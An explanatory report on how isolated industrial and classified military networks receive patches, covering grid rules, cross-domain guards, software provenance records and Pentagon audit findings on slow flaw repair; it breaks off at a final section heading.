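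Some critics find the timetable too demanding, and others find it too slow. A writer at Energy Central questions whether companies need to check every version of every product every 35 days, and would prefer rules based on risk. AssurX (2026), a software vendor, objects that attackers won't wait out two 35-day windows, and reports that companies violate CIP-007 more often than any other NERC standard. Both complaints are fair, because the rule sets the same deadline for a trivial flaw as for one that attackers are already using. But it does ensure that someone looks at each patch, which has some value in an industry where equipment can otherwise go unexamined for a decade.

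### Nuclear plants

NERC exempts systems that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission regulates under a plant's own cyber security plan. US nuclear plants generally place their safety and control systems behind air gaps or data diodes that only let data out. Staff carry updates in on portable media. They reserve specific drives and laptops for specific tasks, scan them at a dedicated station before connecting them to plant equipment, and keep records of their use.

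The outward diode lets the plant's control systems report which software versions they run and whether the last update succeeded, which systems on a secret network cannot do. The team that prepares the media therefore knows what to bring. But the diode cannot block a drive that someone carries past it, so the plant depends on its media controls for protection against harmful updates.

A patch that requires a reactor shutdown may have to wait until the next refueling outage. US reactors normally refuel every 18 to 24 months, so the average wait would be 9 to 12 months if patches come out evenly over the cycle.

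### How long plants have taken

*Characterizing and Modeling Patching Practices of Industrial Control Systems* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2017) is the best-known measurement of patching in industrial systems, though it is nearly ten years old. It tracked more than 100,000 internet-visible industrial devices and found that fewer than 30% had moved to a patched version within 60 days of a vulnerability's disclosure.

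The study relied on internet scans, which only find devices that answer from the internet, so it includes no air-gapped equipment. Its result could be too high or too low for isolated plants. Owners who leave a controller open to the internet may also be careless about patches, in which case isolated plants would do better. But isolated plants could also do worse. Exposed devices are easy to update remotely, and their owners have more reason to hurry, whereas staff at an isolated plant have to carry the patch in, and managers there may feel safe without it.

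A simple calculation shows how little the scan can settle. Let s be the share of all devices that are exposed, and let r₁ and r₂ be the shares of exposed and isolated devices patched within 60 days. The overall rate is

r = s·r₁ + (1 − s)·r₂

If one device in ten were exposed (s = 0.1) and 30% of those were patched in time, the overall on-time patching rate could be anywhere from 3% to 93%, because nobody scanned the isolated devices. Comparing scans over time can also be misleading. When an owner moves a device behind a firewall, it disappears from later scans, even though the move may have improved its security more than a patch would.

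Data from inside plants avoids this problem, but plants that let a security company monitor them are probably more careful than average. The security company CyberX examined traffic from 850 industrial networks between September 2017 and September 2018. It found obsolete Windows systems at 53% of the sites and at least one connection to the public internet at 40%, according to Dark Reading's *Industrial Systems Suffer From Poor Patching, Bad Password Practices*. aDolus cites figures showing that 60% of controllers at Microsoft's customers ran firmware with eight or more exploitable flaws, although updates had been available for over ten years. Neither result gives a delay in days, but an annual shutdown cannot explain ten years of missed updates, so many owners must have stopped patching or never started.

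Newer figures cast doubt on how isolated plants are. In September 2026 the security company Forescout reported that only 13% of the operational-technology network segments it analysed were fully isolated. Industrial and medical devices often shared segments with ordinary business equipment (Kovacs, 2026, *Only 13% of OT Network Segments Are Fully Isolated*). *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) describes a survey of 696 practitioners by SANS, a security training organisation. About 34% had had an incident in their industrial systems in the past year, 1.7 times the 2025 rate, and 72% of those incidents caused downtime.

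### Disconnecting before patching

Plants that cannot patch quickly can try to make their unpatched machines harder to reach. Patrick Miller argues for this in *AI Attacks on OT*, which the consultancy Ampyx Cyber published on 1 December 2026. Owners have never been able to patch control systems as fast as attackers move, and they can't meet a three-day deadline like the one CISA set for federal agencies this year. Patching has to wait for the vendor and the next shutdown, but an owner can take a device off the internet without waiting for either. Miller therefore recommends putting control systems behind a single, well-guarded managed entry point.

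He wrote the article in response to an alert that CISA had issued the day before, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026). The alert covers tools that use language models to automate stages of an attack. CISA has responded to numerous incidents involving these tools, some at critical infrastructure organisations. It finds that they increase the speed and scale of attacks but don't change the techniques or the vulnerabilities targeted. CISA first advises limiting the number of internet-facing systems, then patching promptly. Where prompt patching isn't feasible, it suggests removing the system or adding other protections.

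Ampyx Cyber cites a Microsoft report on a group that used one of these tools to attempt sign-ins at more than 2,250 organisations, at 2,900 attempts a minute. In several cases the group gained privileged access to cloud systems within three hours. This shows how fast attackers now move in office and cloud systems, which differ a good deal from turbine controllers. For plants, Miller relies on the scanning company Censys's count of 134,000 internet-exposed industrial hosts, and on incidents this year in which he thinks reachable devices mattered more than unpatched ones. The count doesn't show how many of those hosts attackers have entered.

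Another part of the case would hold without AI. Britain's NCSC has seen these tools exploit weaknesses including default passwords and missing authentication, which patches rarely fix. Even a fully updated controller, if it accepts commands from anyone, is safe only while strangers cannot reach it.

Invented figures help to show how far the argument goes. Suppose attackers make 100 serious attempts a year on a control network over the internet, infected media and laptops bring in 2 more, and prompt patching would defeat half of all attempts:

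| Defence | Successful attempts per year |
|---|---|
| Neither | 102 |
| Prompt patching only | 51 |
| No internet exposure only | 2 |
| Both | 1 |

In this example, removing exposure reduces risk much more than patching does, and under these assumptions it would reduce risk more whenever internet attempts outnumbered the others. But a plant that is already isolated starts at the third row, with no exposure left to remove, and patching would halve its remaining risk.

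That remaining risk comes from the equipment people bring into the plant. A contractor servicing a turbine may bring a laptop that was on another customer's network the week before, and an engineer may bring a drive with new settings. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, reached Iran's uranium-enrichment plant at Natanz even though the plant's control network was cut off from the internet. It could spread on USB drives through Windows flaws that had no patch at the time, so patching would not have stopped its first infections, though it does stop later malware that reuses known flaws. NERC requires companies to protect the physical ports on their most important grid systems against unnecessary use, but it lists signs as an example of acceptable protection.

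An intruder who gets past the single entry point also gains more when the machines inside are unpatched. In the SANS survey, companies detected 41% of incidents within 24 hours, down from more than half in 2024 and 2025. Forescout often found control equipment on the same network segment as office computers, where one infected laptop may reach all of that equipment.

Disconnection also has practical limits. *Let's Talk About Why all This OT Stuff is Connected* (Carhart, 2026) describes an incident responder's frustration at hearing office-security specialists ask, after every attack, why plants don't just unplug. A water company may have pumping stations spread over hundreds of kilometres, and suppliers often maintain equipment remotely. For most plants, the argument for reducing exposure first is right about the order of work, since closing an open connection is usually quicker and more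 effective than any single patch, but it is not a reason for an isolated plant to stop patching.

### Running a plant cut off for months

Governments now want normally connected plants to be able to isolate themselves in a crisis. In *CI Fortify* (2025), the Australian Signals Directorate asks operators to be able to cut their vital systems off from all other networks for three months while still delivering critical services, and to rebuild those systems quickly. CISA, which started its own version in May 2026, tells operators to plan to run in isolation "for weeks to months", as Cybersecurity Dive reports, and to assume that in a conflict outside connections will be unreliable and attackers will already have some access to the control network. The programme is voluntary, but the law firm Crowell & Moring, in *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure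 Resilience* (2026), interprets it as an emerging expectation of what operators should be able to do.

In joint guidance from July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) and its partners recommend cutting connections in stages as a threat grows. In their example, a fictitious electricity company first stops remote workers from reaching the control systems, second stops remote access from its own offices, and third cuts every link between the control systems and other company networks. Fourth, it drops its less important links to other utilities' control systems, and fifth, it isolates its vital systems completely. An automatic chain of update servers would stop working at the third stage. Staff would then have to carry updates in by hand unless the plant had already installed a diode or cross-domain solution, which the agencies say can keep some data moving. The agencies also warn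 that a badly deployed diode can disrupt operations.

The agencies acknowledge that isolated systems will fall behind on patches. They also expect more infected media, because operators will use drives to move data that used to travel over the network. The stations that scan these drives may also stop receiving malware signatures. After three months without updates, a station would check every incoming drive against an outdated list of malware when the plant most depended on scanning. An operator could avoid this by keeping the station outside the isolated network, with its own connection for signatures, or by bringing in signature files and checking their hashes before anything else enters the network.

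Three months of isolation is also longer than the grid's patch timetable allows, since a patch released on the first day would reach its 70-day limit with 20 days left. NERC suspends its log-keeping rule in what it calls exceptional circumstances, but its patching rules have no such exception. A company would have to carry the patch in or write a mitigation plan, and the isolation itself would be a good protection to list in that plan. Either way, someone still has to evaluate new patches every 35 days, so a team outside must know what the plant runs and should have an up-to-date inventory before the connection closes.

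Before disconnecting, operators would also need to set up firmware stores, backups, login services and clocks inside the control network. The agencies list these among the systems that control networks often share with the rest of the company. A plant that keeps its only copy of a controller's firmware on an office server cannot rebuild that controller once it has disconnected. Outside help may also be scarce, because every operator will want the same vendors and contractors at once. In the SANS survey, 58% of respondents said they would be out of operation within a year if their main automation vendor disappeared, and 68% said that losing one or two veteran employees would delay their response or create severe operational risk.

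Few plants have shown that they could keep running while disconnected. In a separate SANS questionnaire, answered by a small group of security chiefs, all of them expected to keep running if attackers took over their office networks. Only 15% of the practitioners said their critical processes could run safely by hand for more than 48 hours without central control, and 40% didn't know. Running by hand is harder than running in isolation, because an isolated plant still has its own control computers. But those computers would be missing three months of patches, and an attacker who got in before the plant disconnected might already have damaged them.

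After 90 days of isolation, the plant would have about three monthly sets of Windows patches to install, along with whatever its equipment makers had released. If it reconnected first and downloaded them afterwards, attackers could reach machines with flaws that had been public for up to three months. It is safer to bring the patches in on media, test and install them, and then reconnect, though this keeps the plant isolated for as long as the testing takes.

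## Sending software from unclassified to secret networks through a guard

For years, US military software teams also often moved new programs onto secret networks by burning them to a CD and carrying it across. In June 2025 the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs shared networks for the US military, announced an automatic route for Citadel, its software factory (a shared set of tools for writing, testing and storing programs). Citadel has separate environments for unclassified and secret work. It can now move data between them through a cross-domain solution from Amazon Web Services (AWS), according to Mohseni's *DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization, extends software transfer capability to customers* (2025).

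DISA labels the two environments IL5 and IL6, after the impact levels that the Pentagon uses to grade cloud services. According to NetApp, a data-storage company, IL5 covers the more sensitive unclassified information, including data from mission-critical systems, while IL6 covers information classified as secret. IL5 is separate from the open internet, so a package from outside has to enter IL5 before it can cross to IL6.

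DISA began this work around 2020 because much of its command-and-control software runs on SIPRNet, the Pentagon's main secret network, which had no department-wide software factory at the time. *Making DevSecOps More Available*, a conference report from the military communications association AFCEA, puts the number of tools in Citadel at 20 to 25.

Mohseni promises a faster process and quicker access to information, but gives no transfer times from before or after the change. He doesn't say how much data crosses, which file types the system accepts, whether a person reviews each transfer or whether anything may return to the unclassified network. He doesn't name the Amazon product, but it may be AWS Diode, a managed service described in an AWS (2024) white paper on cross-domain solutions. Diode moves files from one cloud security domain to another and can carry compiled code for automated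 build systems, which is what a software factory needs.

### Inside a guard

A guard connects networks of different sensitivity and blocks everything by default. It extracts the content from incoming traffic, inspects it and sends an approved version onwards in new traffic, without forwarding any of the original packets. A firewall, by contrast, usually connects networks of the same sensitivity and forwards the packets that meet its rules.

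Many guards have separate low and high halves. SealingTech's *Building Cybersecurity for Multi-Domain Operations* describes how data enters the low half through a protocol adapter, passes several filters, crosses to the high half, passes more filters and leaves through a second adapter. An attacker who took over the low half would still have to get past the filters in the high half.

When someone on the unclassified (low) side sends a Word document, the guard first confirms that the sender has permission to use this route. It then ends the network connection and carries the content across by a different, simpler protocol. This step, called a protocol break, stops malformed packets from reaching the network software they were built to exploit on the secret (high) side.

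Next, the guard checks that the file really is a Word document and that its rules allow Word documents. It takes out the photograph and the spreadsheet and treats each as a separate file. It also has to decrypt anything encrypted so that it can inspect the contents.

The guard then builds a new file from only those elements of the document that fit the format's specification. It can also convert the photograph to another format, which changes the bytes but not how the picture looks, so code hidden in the old bytes does not survive. The Australian Cyber Security Centre considers this more effective than conventional malware detection, which depends on recognising the threat. Guards also scan for malware, so they need regular signature updates of their own.

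Release rules then determine whether the file may go to its destination. A fixed-format message should have a field for its classification, which the guard compares with the level of the receiving network. Guards also monitor the size, number and timing of transfers, since an unexpected batch overnight may mean someone has broken into the sending system. The guard logs each decision, and it should stop all transfers if one of its parts fails.

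Guards send some files to a human reviewer. An article from CSIAC, a Pentagon information centre for cybersecurity, describes how this works in ISSE, a guard that the US Air Force Research Laboratory developed. When a filter flags a file, ISSE moves it from the queue to a reviewer's inbox, and a site can require a second reviewer. However, people are poor at finding hidden content without technical help, and the Australian guide warns that they get worse as files become longer or more frequent. A reviewer can read a two-page report but can do little more with a 50-megabyte program than check who sent it and whether the paperwork is in order.

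The Air Force introduced the first version of the ISSE guard in 1988 to pass only threat-update messages. By the time of the article, ISSE handled more than 140 file types, with a separate path and set of rules for each direction. It accepts only files smaller than 2 gigabytes. A tool first fielded in 2015 cuts larger files into pieces, sends them through in parallel and reassembles them on the other side. A 200-gigabyte language model would need more than 100 pieces. Cutting also makes scanning harder, because neither piece contains the whole of a malicious pattern that lies across a cut. Someone therefore has to scan the complete file before it is cut or after it is reassembled.

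### Why programs are harder to check than text

A guard can check structured text, such as the indicator lists described earlier, by its format alone. Owl Cyber Defense's *Learn About Commercial Cross Domain Solutions* describes a simple pipeline for fixed-format messages, in which each filter does one job and passes the result to the next.

A format check cannot show what a program will do. Fred Cohen, who wrote the 1983 virus described earlier, proved that no detection program can correctly sort every possible program into viruses and harmless code. Scanners catch known malware and some suspicious behaviour, but can miss a carefully written backdoor.

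Rebuilding does not help much with programs either. A photograph is still usable after small changes to its bytes, but a program may crash. Even a harmless change would invalidate the maker's digital signature, so the high side could no longer confirm where the program came from. The guard therefore has to either deliver a program unchanged or block it.

Containers and patches have the same problem on a larger scale. A container image often includes much of a small operating system. A guard can unpack the image and scan each file, but it has to forward the original unchanged because other software identifies the image by a hash of its contents. A patch is typically a compressed package of replacement program files with instructions for installing them.

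Trust in software therefore has to rest mainly on evidence of where it came from.

### Signatures, hashes and component lists

Everfox, which sells guards, describes how to transfer Windows patches in *Importing Updates into an Air-Gapped Network*. A server outside the isolated network downloads the patches and checks their signatures, and an export tool writes a manifest for each update. The transfer software checks hashes in transit, and the receiving tool compares what arrived with the manifest. A second update server, inside the isolated network, checks the signatures again before importing anything. By default, the process runs once a day. Everfox says staff can deploy it in as little as 30 minutes, but that cannot include the time needed for official approval of the guard.

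Repeating the checks catches tampering at different points along the route, but not a bad patch that the vendor itself has signed. Computers on the high side are also isolated, so they can't check online whether a certificate's issuer has withdrawn it, for instance after its key was stolen. Someone has to bring in the lists of withdrawn certificates along with the patches.

Software that the military builds itself needs more evidence, because a development team's signature shows only that the team released the file. Most modern programs contain many open-source packages, and the team may have written only a small part of the code. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction in force since 8 September, therefore calls for a software bill of materials, which lists the components; provenance records, which show where the software originated and how the team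 built it; and attestations, which give the software a chain of custody that others can verify cryptographically. The instruction covers all software that runs on the department's networks.

These records are structured text, so a guard can inspect them far more thoroughly than the program they describe. It can confirm that every file in a bundle has an entry, that the hashes match and that a trusted build system signed the result. The records are only as reliable as that build system, because an intruder who controlled it could produce a backdoored program whose records pass all of these checks.

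Sonatype's *An Air Gap Doesn’t Remove the Supply Chain* argues that transfer checks today cover malware, file type and origin but not which components a file contains, so a clean file from a known source can still bring in a component with a serious flaw. Sonatype sells component-analysis tools and paid to publish the article. Its test case, the open-source software of a flight-control system, also shows a weakness of such tools. A scan of the components that ship found no violations, but a third of them had no usable version number, so the scanner could not have matched them to any list of vulnerable versions.

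A component list is also useful long after the crossing. If staff on the high side keep it, they can check it against each new delivery of vulnerability data to find programs with newly discovered flaws, without telling anyone outside what the secret network runs. In the same test, the most serious flaw was in a library used only for testing during development. Knowing that avoided a needless repair, which on an isolated network may require another transfer.

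### Raise the Bar and the approved list

Raise the Bar is the US government's programme for making cross-domain solutions harder to break. An office within the National Security Agency (NSA) runs it and applies it to every such system that protects US classified information or that American companies sell abroad. NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office* gives the programme's general aims, but the agency keeps the detailed requirements on restricted government sites, so outsiders can describe the approval process better than the tests.

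*Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)*, a Pentagon briefing (Adam, 2024), describes how cross domain products are approved for use. The NSA office revises the requirements every year in response to new threats and newly discovered flaws. A laboratory installs each new product, trains its staff to use it and tests all its features, including those a particular customer does not plan to use. The laboratory also tests any changes the developer makes later. Products that pass go on a baseline list, and only listed products may go into service. Each installation then needs its own tests and risk assessment, and sometimes approval from several officials because the two networks have different owners.

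The *Army Cross Domain Solution Assessment and Authorization Policy* (2024) allows U.S. Army organisations to request only products that the NSA office has approved. The list of approved products is on SIPRNet, so a company without access cannot use it to look up competitors.

These rules favour a few established products. Adam estimates that building a new guard takes at least two to five years and costs millions of dollars. AFRL's *X-ARBITOR* mentions months of laboratory assessment for an existing guard that reached the list. If development and testing cost $5 million, a developer with five customers has to recover $1 million from each, while one with 200 customers needs only $25,000 from each. The annual revisions add to the cost. Owl Cyber Defense's *A Brief Note on Raise the Bar and One-Way Transfer* expected better security, higher prices and fewer vendors.

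Everfox says in *Share Sensitive Intelligence Rapidly* that one of its guards has been on the list since 2001, and Boeing claims in *HardwareWall cross-domain data protection* to have hundreds of installations over more than 20 years. Adam also reports strong pressure on organisations to give up their own guards and use shared ones, which specialist providers run for many customers at lower long-term cost. Citadel fits this pattern because its users can share DISA's crossing instead of each buying and defending their own.

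Relying on a few products also has drawbacks. A flaw in a widely used guard would expose many networks at once, and according to the Australian guide, a shared system has more connections to attack and a more complicated design. Changes can also be slow. AWS notes that once a guard is approved, even changing its message rules without affecting that approval can be cumbersome. If a team adopts a new package format, the guard may block it until someone has written, tested and approved a rule for it.

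### Sending a complete bundle

Because an isolated network cannot fetch a missing package, the sender has to include everything a program depends on. If a program needs 100 packages and each has a 99% chance of being present and correct, the chance of a complete bundle is about 37%, assuming that mistakes are independent. The guard can also make a bundle incomplete by rejecting a single file. The high side should therefore not install a bundle until every item on its manifest has arrived.

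Versions matter as well as packages. Shabelnyk, Frangoudis and colleagues (2021), in *Updating Service-Based Software Systems in Air-Gapped Environments*, a study led from the technical university TU Wien, took a case from the organisation that verifies the nuclear test ban. Its inspectors would travel to the site of a suspected explosion with computer systems that have no link to the internet and, in some cases, none to each other. If the host country supplied a radiation-measuring instrument, the laboratory application might have to move from version 3.8.2 to 3.9.1 to work with it. That one update would force four others:

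| Application | Version the new laboratory software needs | Version selected |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory field application | Exactly 3.1.0 | 3.1.0 |
| Field application | Any 7.9 release | 7.9.0 |
| Planning application, receiving area | Any 20.1 release | 20.1.0 |
| Planning application, working area | Any 20.1 release | 20.1.0 |

An officer who brought only the laboratory update would have to make a second trip or leave the inspectors with applications that no longer worked together.

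Shabelnyk and colleagues turned the choice of versions into a logic problem. Each dependency becomes an implication, such as

Laboratory 3.9.x → Field 7.9.x

Further conditions specify which versions are available, which ones the user wants to upgrade to, and that each component must have exactly one version. A program called a solver then searches for a combination of versions that satisfies all the logical conditions. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large case, but solvers handle many practical cases well.

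The study compared two strategies. ALL-VER finds a valid answer, records it, forbids it and runs the solver again, until no answers remain. An officer can then choose by another criterion, such as a version that has run elsewhere for months. MAX-VER goes through the components one at a time, picks the newest valid version of each and fixes that choice before moving on. It does less work, but its result can depend on the order of the components. If the newest version of component A works only with an old version of B, starting with A gives a new A and an old B, and starting with B may give the reverse.

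Fifteen components with 50 versions each have about 3 × 10²⁵ possible combinations. Both strategies finished in seconds on an ordinary laptop and used little memory. However, the researchers generated the version data themselves and set the dependencies so that a valid answer always existed. They tested no more than about 20 components, while a large military system may have hundreds. They measured the time to choose versions but not the time to deliver them.

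The method also assumes that the outside team knows what the isolated system is running. The inspectors' organisation can keep such a record because it prepares its own equipment before departure, but the inventory of a secret network is usually secret too. The outside team can instead send a catalogue of available versions up through the guard, which is easy because it is structured text, and the solver can run on the high side. Someone then has to get approval to send the resulting list of packages back down.

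Shabelnyk and colleagues did not check the dependencies that developers declared, so a solver can produce a bundle that satisfies them all and still fails. Testing the bundle on a disconnected low-side machine would catch many of these errors before the transfer.

### How much time a guard saves

No military software programme appears to have published transfer times from before and after it adopted a guard. DISA could probably produce them, because a guard's logs should record when each file entered and left.

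The figures that do exist measure other things. Everfox advertises a rate of more than 9 gigabytes a second for its fastest guard, which would move a 10-gigabyte bundle in just over a second. Inspection would add to that time, since unpacking and scanning a large container can take much longer than moving it. A brochure from Everfox (2025) suggests that delivering one AI-enabled logistics tool to several government networks "might currently take months", but this is an illustration rather than a measurement.

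Bryon Kroger says in *Rapid software delivery is possible inside DoW* that Kessel Run, a software factory he co-founded, took an average of 124 days to bring five applications from concept to operation, and that a Space Force factory averaged 64 days for eight. Both figures include design and programming, and Kroger does not say how much of the time was spent moving files between networks.

US Army Cyber Command built a platform that cut security approval of new software from months to a couple of hours, according to Wills (2026), in *ArCTIC platform reduces program authorization time from months to hours*. This is the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison. DISA staff also attributed much of the delay to approval. At the AFCEA conference, one complained that every change to a program brings a change request and paperwork, with no common standard for what counts as a change. Another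 cited a Carnegie Mellon University study that traced the agency's problems to managers who wanted to approve every release personally, and found none that were technical.

Suppose approval takes 90 days, waiting for a weekly disc run adds an average of 3.5 days, and burning and carrying the discs takes another day. A guard that runs continuously would save about 4.5 of those 94.5 days, or 5%, while cutting approval to one day would save 89 days. A guard could save a larger share of the delay for routine updates. For example, a daily file of antivirus signatures needs no fresh approval each time, so the wait for the next disc may be most of its delay, and a guard could remove nearly all of that wait.

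## What audits of Pentagon networks found about patching

The Pentagon's inspector general audits how well the US military finds and repairs flaws in its networks, including some classified ones. DoW OIG (2026), a summary issued on 29 June, draws lessons from 12 reports published between March 2019 and May 2026. The office's initials were DoD OIG until September 2025, when an executive order gave the Department of Defense a second name, the Department of War. The department runs more than 15,000 networks and cloud environments, and the office does not report separately on the classified ones.

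The 12 reports contain 41 recommendations on vulnerabilities and patches, of which 35 are closed and 6 are open. The office closes a recommendation once it has verified that managers did what they agreed to do. Three of the open ones probably come from DoW OIG's *Audit of Cyber Vulnerabilities Impacting Department of the Air Force* (2026), because managers had agreed to all three of its recommendations but had completed none when the audit came out in May. The closure rate is a poor guide to patching speed, because managers can often satisfy a recommendation by adopting a new procedure, and auditors kept finding the same weaknesses in different parts of the department over seven years.

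### How flaws accumulate

DoW OIG describes two sequences of failures that give attackers a way in. One starts with irregular use of vulnerability scanners, programs that check machines against a database of known flaws. Staff who scan irregularly miss some flaws, and they may be slow to repair those they do find. An intruder who enters through one neglected machine can then move across the network towards sensitive mission data. A second scan after patching provides independent evidence that the patch removed the flaw.

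The other sequence starts with a patch that is available but not installed. Staff miss tests, officials defer approvals, and the update reaches some machines but not others. Meanwhile, people publish code that exploits the flaw, so attacking the unpatched machines takes less skill.

A backlog of this kind can keep growing, unlike the fixed delays in the earlier courier example. Suppose a site receives 50 patches a month but can test and approve only 40. After a year it has 120 waiting, and if staff handle them in order, a new patch waits three months. A faster courier would not shorten that wait. The office advises starting with flaws that attackers are known to exploit and with systems that serve as entrances to a network, which at least moves the most urgent patches to the front.

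The office expects AI to add to the pressure. It describes a test in which a model from an unnamed developer found more than 10,000 high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities and created exploits for every major operating system and web browser. Attackers can now target a newly known weakness within hours rather than weeks, so the office wants officials to reconsider their patching timelines.

The first effect on an isolated network may be more patches. If vendors fixed all 10,000 flaws and 1% of them affected the site in the example, its staff would have 100 extra patches, or two and a half months' work. Isolation gives the site some protection in the meantime, because an attacker still has to get a new exploit into the network. The office did not account for this protection in its warning.

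### Old flaws at missile defence sites

The most specific findings come from DoD OIG's *Security Controls at DoD Facilities for Protecting Ballistic Missile Defense System* (2018). The audit came out three months before the period the 2026 summary covers, so its recommendations are not among the 41.

Auditors visited 5 of the 104 facilities that held technical information on the missile defence system, such as engineering drawings and source code. They examined only classified networks, because the facilities kept none of this information on unclassified ones. The five were not a statistical sample, so the results may not hold for the other 99.

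The auditors tested patching by comparing pairs of scans from the first half of 2018. If a flaw appeared in both scans of a network, staff had not fixed it in between. At three of the five facilities, administrators had left known flaws open, including critical ones, which would probably give an intruder privileged access to servers. For example, three flaws first identified in 1990, 2013 and 2016 were still open in April 2018. A military alert required every organisation to repair a fourth flaw or enter it in a dated plan by 6 June 2017, but one site had done neither by July 2018.

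The dates show when each flaw became known, which may be before it appeared on these networks. A machine installed in 2017 can have a flaw from 2013 on its first day. A weakness known since 1990 is also more likely to be an insecure setting or an obsolete service than a missing patch, though the redactions hide which it was. The auditors' scans show only that each of the three oldest flaws stayed open for two or three months. That is still much longer than the limits at one of the facilities, where an official said staff had to deal with critical flaws within 7 days and high-severity ones within 30.

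The public version omits the names of the three facilities, the number of flaws they had left open, and most of what an attacker could have done with those flaws.

The other two facilities satisfied the auditors. One had only "informational" findings left, which have no significant effect on security. The second still had medium and low-severity flaws in June 2018 but had a plan to fix them by 30 July 2019. A site can follow the rules and still take more than a year to fix a flaw, as with the mitigation plans that the electricity grid's 35-day rule allows.

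Staff at the failing facilities could not explain why they had left so many flaws out of their plans. The auditors blamed officials who had not checked whether security controls worked. None of the responsible managers commented on the draft report. DoD OIG lists one of its recommendations on timely repairs as open in an undated online entry.

### What the public can see of three later audits

DoD OIG's *Followup Audit on the Military Departments' Security Safeguards Over SIPRNET Access Points* (2019), which covers the Pentagon's main secret network, is classified. According to its public summary, the audit followed up on earlier reports at six Army, Navy and Air Force bases and found that officials had not corrected the earlier problems. Officials could not show that users had approved access forms or had completed their yearly security training.

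The inspector general's office counts this audit among the 12 with findings on vulnerabilities and patches, so the classified text probably mentions patches, although the summary does not. Nextgov's *Problems with Pentagon’s Classified Data Access Could Put Lives at Risk* (2019) reports that the auditors found two more security issues, which the office withheld from the public. One or both may concern unpatched machines.

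Even redacted versions of audits can take years to appear. In September 2018, DoD OIG (2018) answered a request it had received in December 2014 for an earlier audit of the Navy's SIPRNet access points.

The Global Command and Control System gives US commanders a shared picture of forces on land, at sea, in the air and in space, and lets them plan and run operations. DoD OIG's *Audit of Security Controls Over the Department of Defense’s Global Command* (2020) covered 17 security controls at seven critical sites. Staff had implemented nine of them but were inconsistent about the other eight, including vulnerability management. The published part of the report does not give the number or age of the vulnerabilities.

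According to the audit, the problem arose because commanders had not appointed the cybersecurity officials that military rules required, and because local security staff at all seven sites thought that DISA, the agency behind the Citadel software factory, was responsible for the system's controls. Even if DISA had delivered every patch the day it came out, the sites might not have installed it because they thought that was someone else's job.

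In December 2024 DoD OIG published an audit of classified mobile devices, the phones, tablets and laptops used for secret work outside secure buildings. It examined devices at DISA, US European Command and two special operations headquarters, and found that none of the four had complete inventory records. DISA's records lacked four of the six required details, including the user's name and the device's serial number. When auditors interviewed 26 DISA users, three serial numbers did not match the records, and two devices that DISA listed as issued had already been returned. US Special Operations Command took more than seven months to produce an updated list of the devices across its organisation.

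The auditors also checked whether users connected their devices to the network as often as the rules required. They could not tell at DISA or European Command, and the office redacted most of the results for the other two, along with any figures on missing updates. At DISA, an update can be delayed even after it has reached the secret network, because users bring their devices in for updates and the agency cannot ask for a laptop if it doesn't know who has it.

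### How much of the delay comes from the crossing

None of these published findings measures how long a patch took to cross onto a classified network, but the missile defence dates can set a rough limit. In the earlier example, a monthly courier took at most 31 days to deliver a patch, with 30 days of waiting and one of travel. The table compares those 31 days with the minimum age of each flaw, assuming that the flaw became known at the end of the year given and that the auditors looked on the first day of the month.

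| Flaw known by | Still open in | Minimum age | Largest share a monthly courier could explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 1990 | April 2018 | 27 years 3 months | 0.3% |
| End of 2013 | April 2018 | 4 years 3 months | 2% |
| End of 2016 | April 2018 | 15 months | 7% |
| 6 June 2017 | July 2018 | Nearly 13 months | 8% |

These limits hold only if the machine was already in use and someone sent the right patch on the next run. Without an accurate inventory, the team outside might never have sent it. That would be a failure of record-keeping rather than transport, but isolation makes it more likely because a secret network often cannot send out its list of software.

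Isolation alone cannot explain the differences between the five missile defence facilities. All five ran classified networks, yet two kept their flaws under control and three did not. The audit does not describe transfer routes, so the two may have had quicker ones. But scans at the other three had already identified the flaws, and staff there had still not entered most of them in a plan.

Connected devices also fall behind on patches. In a 2023 advisory that DoW OIG cites, auditors found that DISA was offering users of government phones apps with known vulnerabilities. One flaw, which could let an attacker run malicious code, had been public since August 2020, about two and a half years before the advisory. These phones can download updates directly, so couriers and guards did not cause the delay. The office also found that military research contractors had not fixed flaws on time, even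 though their contracts required it.

In DoD OIG's *The DoD's FY 2024 Compliance with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2025), officials acknowledged that as of October 2024 they had no complete list of the third-party software on DoD networks. Without one, nobody can be sure which published patches apply.

Approvals can be slow at both ends of a transfer. The department has designed a continuous form of authorisation, which replaces periodic paperwork with constant monitoring, to let teams release software faster. By September 2024, the official in charge had not approved any system to switch to it, according to DoD OIG. At one of the missile defence sites, staff asked in December 2017 for equipment to detect intruders on their classified network, and nine months later nobody had approved the money. At another, lab users had waited up to eight weeks for network access.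 The wait fell to about one week after a senior official learned of it during the audit and stepped in.

In a May 2026 audit, the Department of War's inspector general checked what the Air Force had done about flaws that earlier assessments had found in critical infrastructure, and gave staff shortages as the main explanation for those left unfixed. According to MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, all five installations lacked people with enough cyber expertise to fix some of the flaws, and nobody had told most owners of the affected control systems about the flaws in their systems. In a 2019 audit of the department's shared network-security equipment, the inspector general found unrepaired critical flaws and operators with too little training, Federal News Network reported.

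These problems probably account for most of the delay in fixing flaws that have been open for years, so a faster crossing would do little for a badly run site. The crossing matters more when staff must fix a flaw within days. If the seven-day limit that one missile defence facility used for critical flaws ran from a patch's release, fewer than a quarter of patches sent by monthly courier would reach the site in time. With a weekly courier, waiting, checking and travel would take an average of 6.5 days in the earlier example, leaving half a day for testing and installation. A well-run site could therefore miss the limit mainly because of the crossing.

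The auditors' method would not detect that problem. A scanner on an isolated network finds only the flaws listed in its database, which arrives by the same route as the patches. If the database is a month old, the scan misses flaws published in the past month. Comparing two scans therefore leaves out the time before a flaw's description crosses the boundary.

Many sites may lack the records needed to tell how much of a patch's delay came from crossing the boundary and how much from waiting inside. Three of the five missile defence facilities did not consistently protect or monitor data on removable media, and some administrators had no means of recording how much data people copied to it. DoD OIG recommended monitoring transfers in both directions, mainly to stop secrets from leaking. A log of those transfers could also show when each patch arrived, and auditors could compare that date with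 the patch's release and installation dates to measure each delay.

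## The three-day patch directive of 2026 and the networks it leaves out

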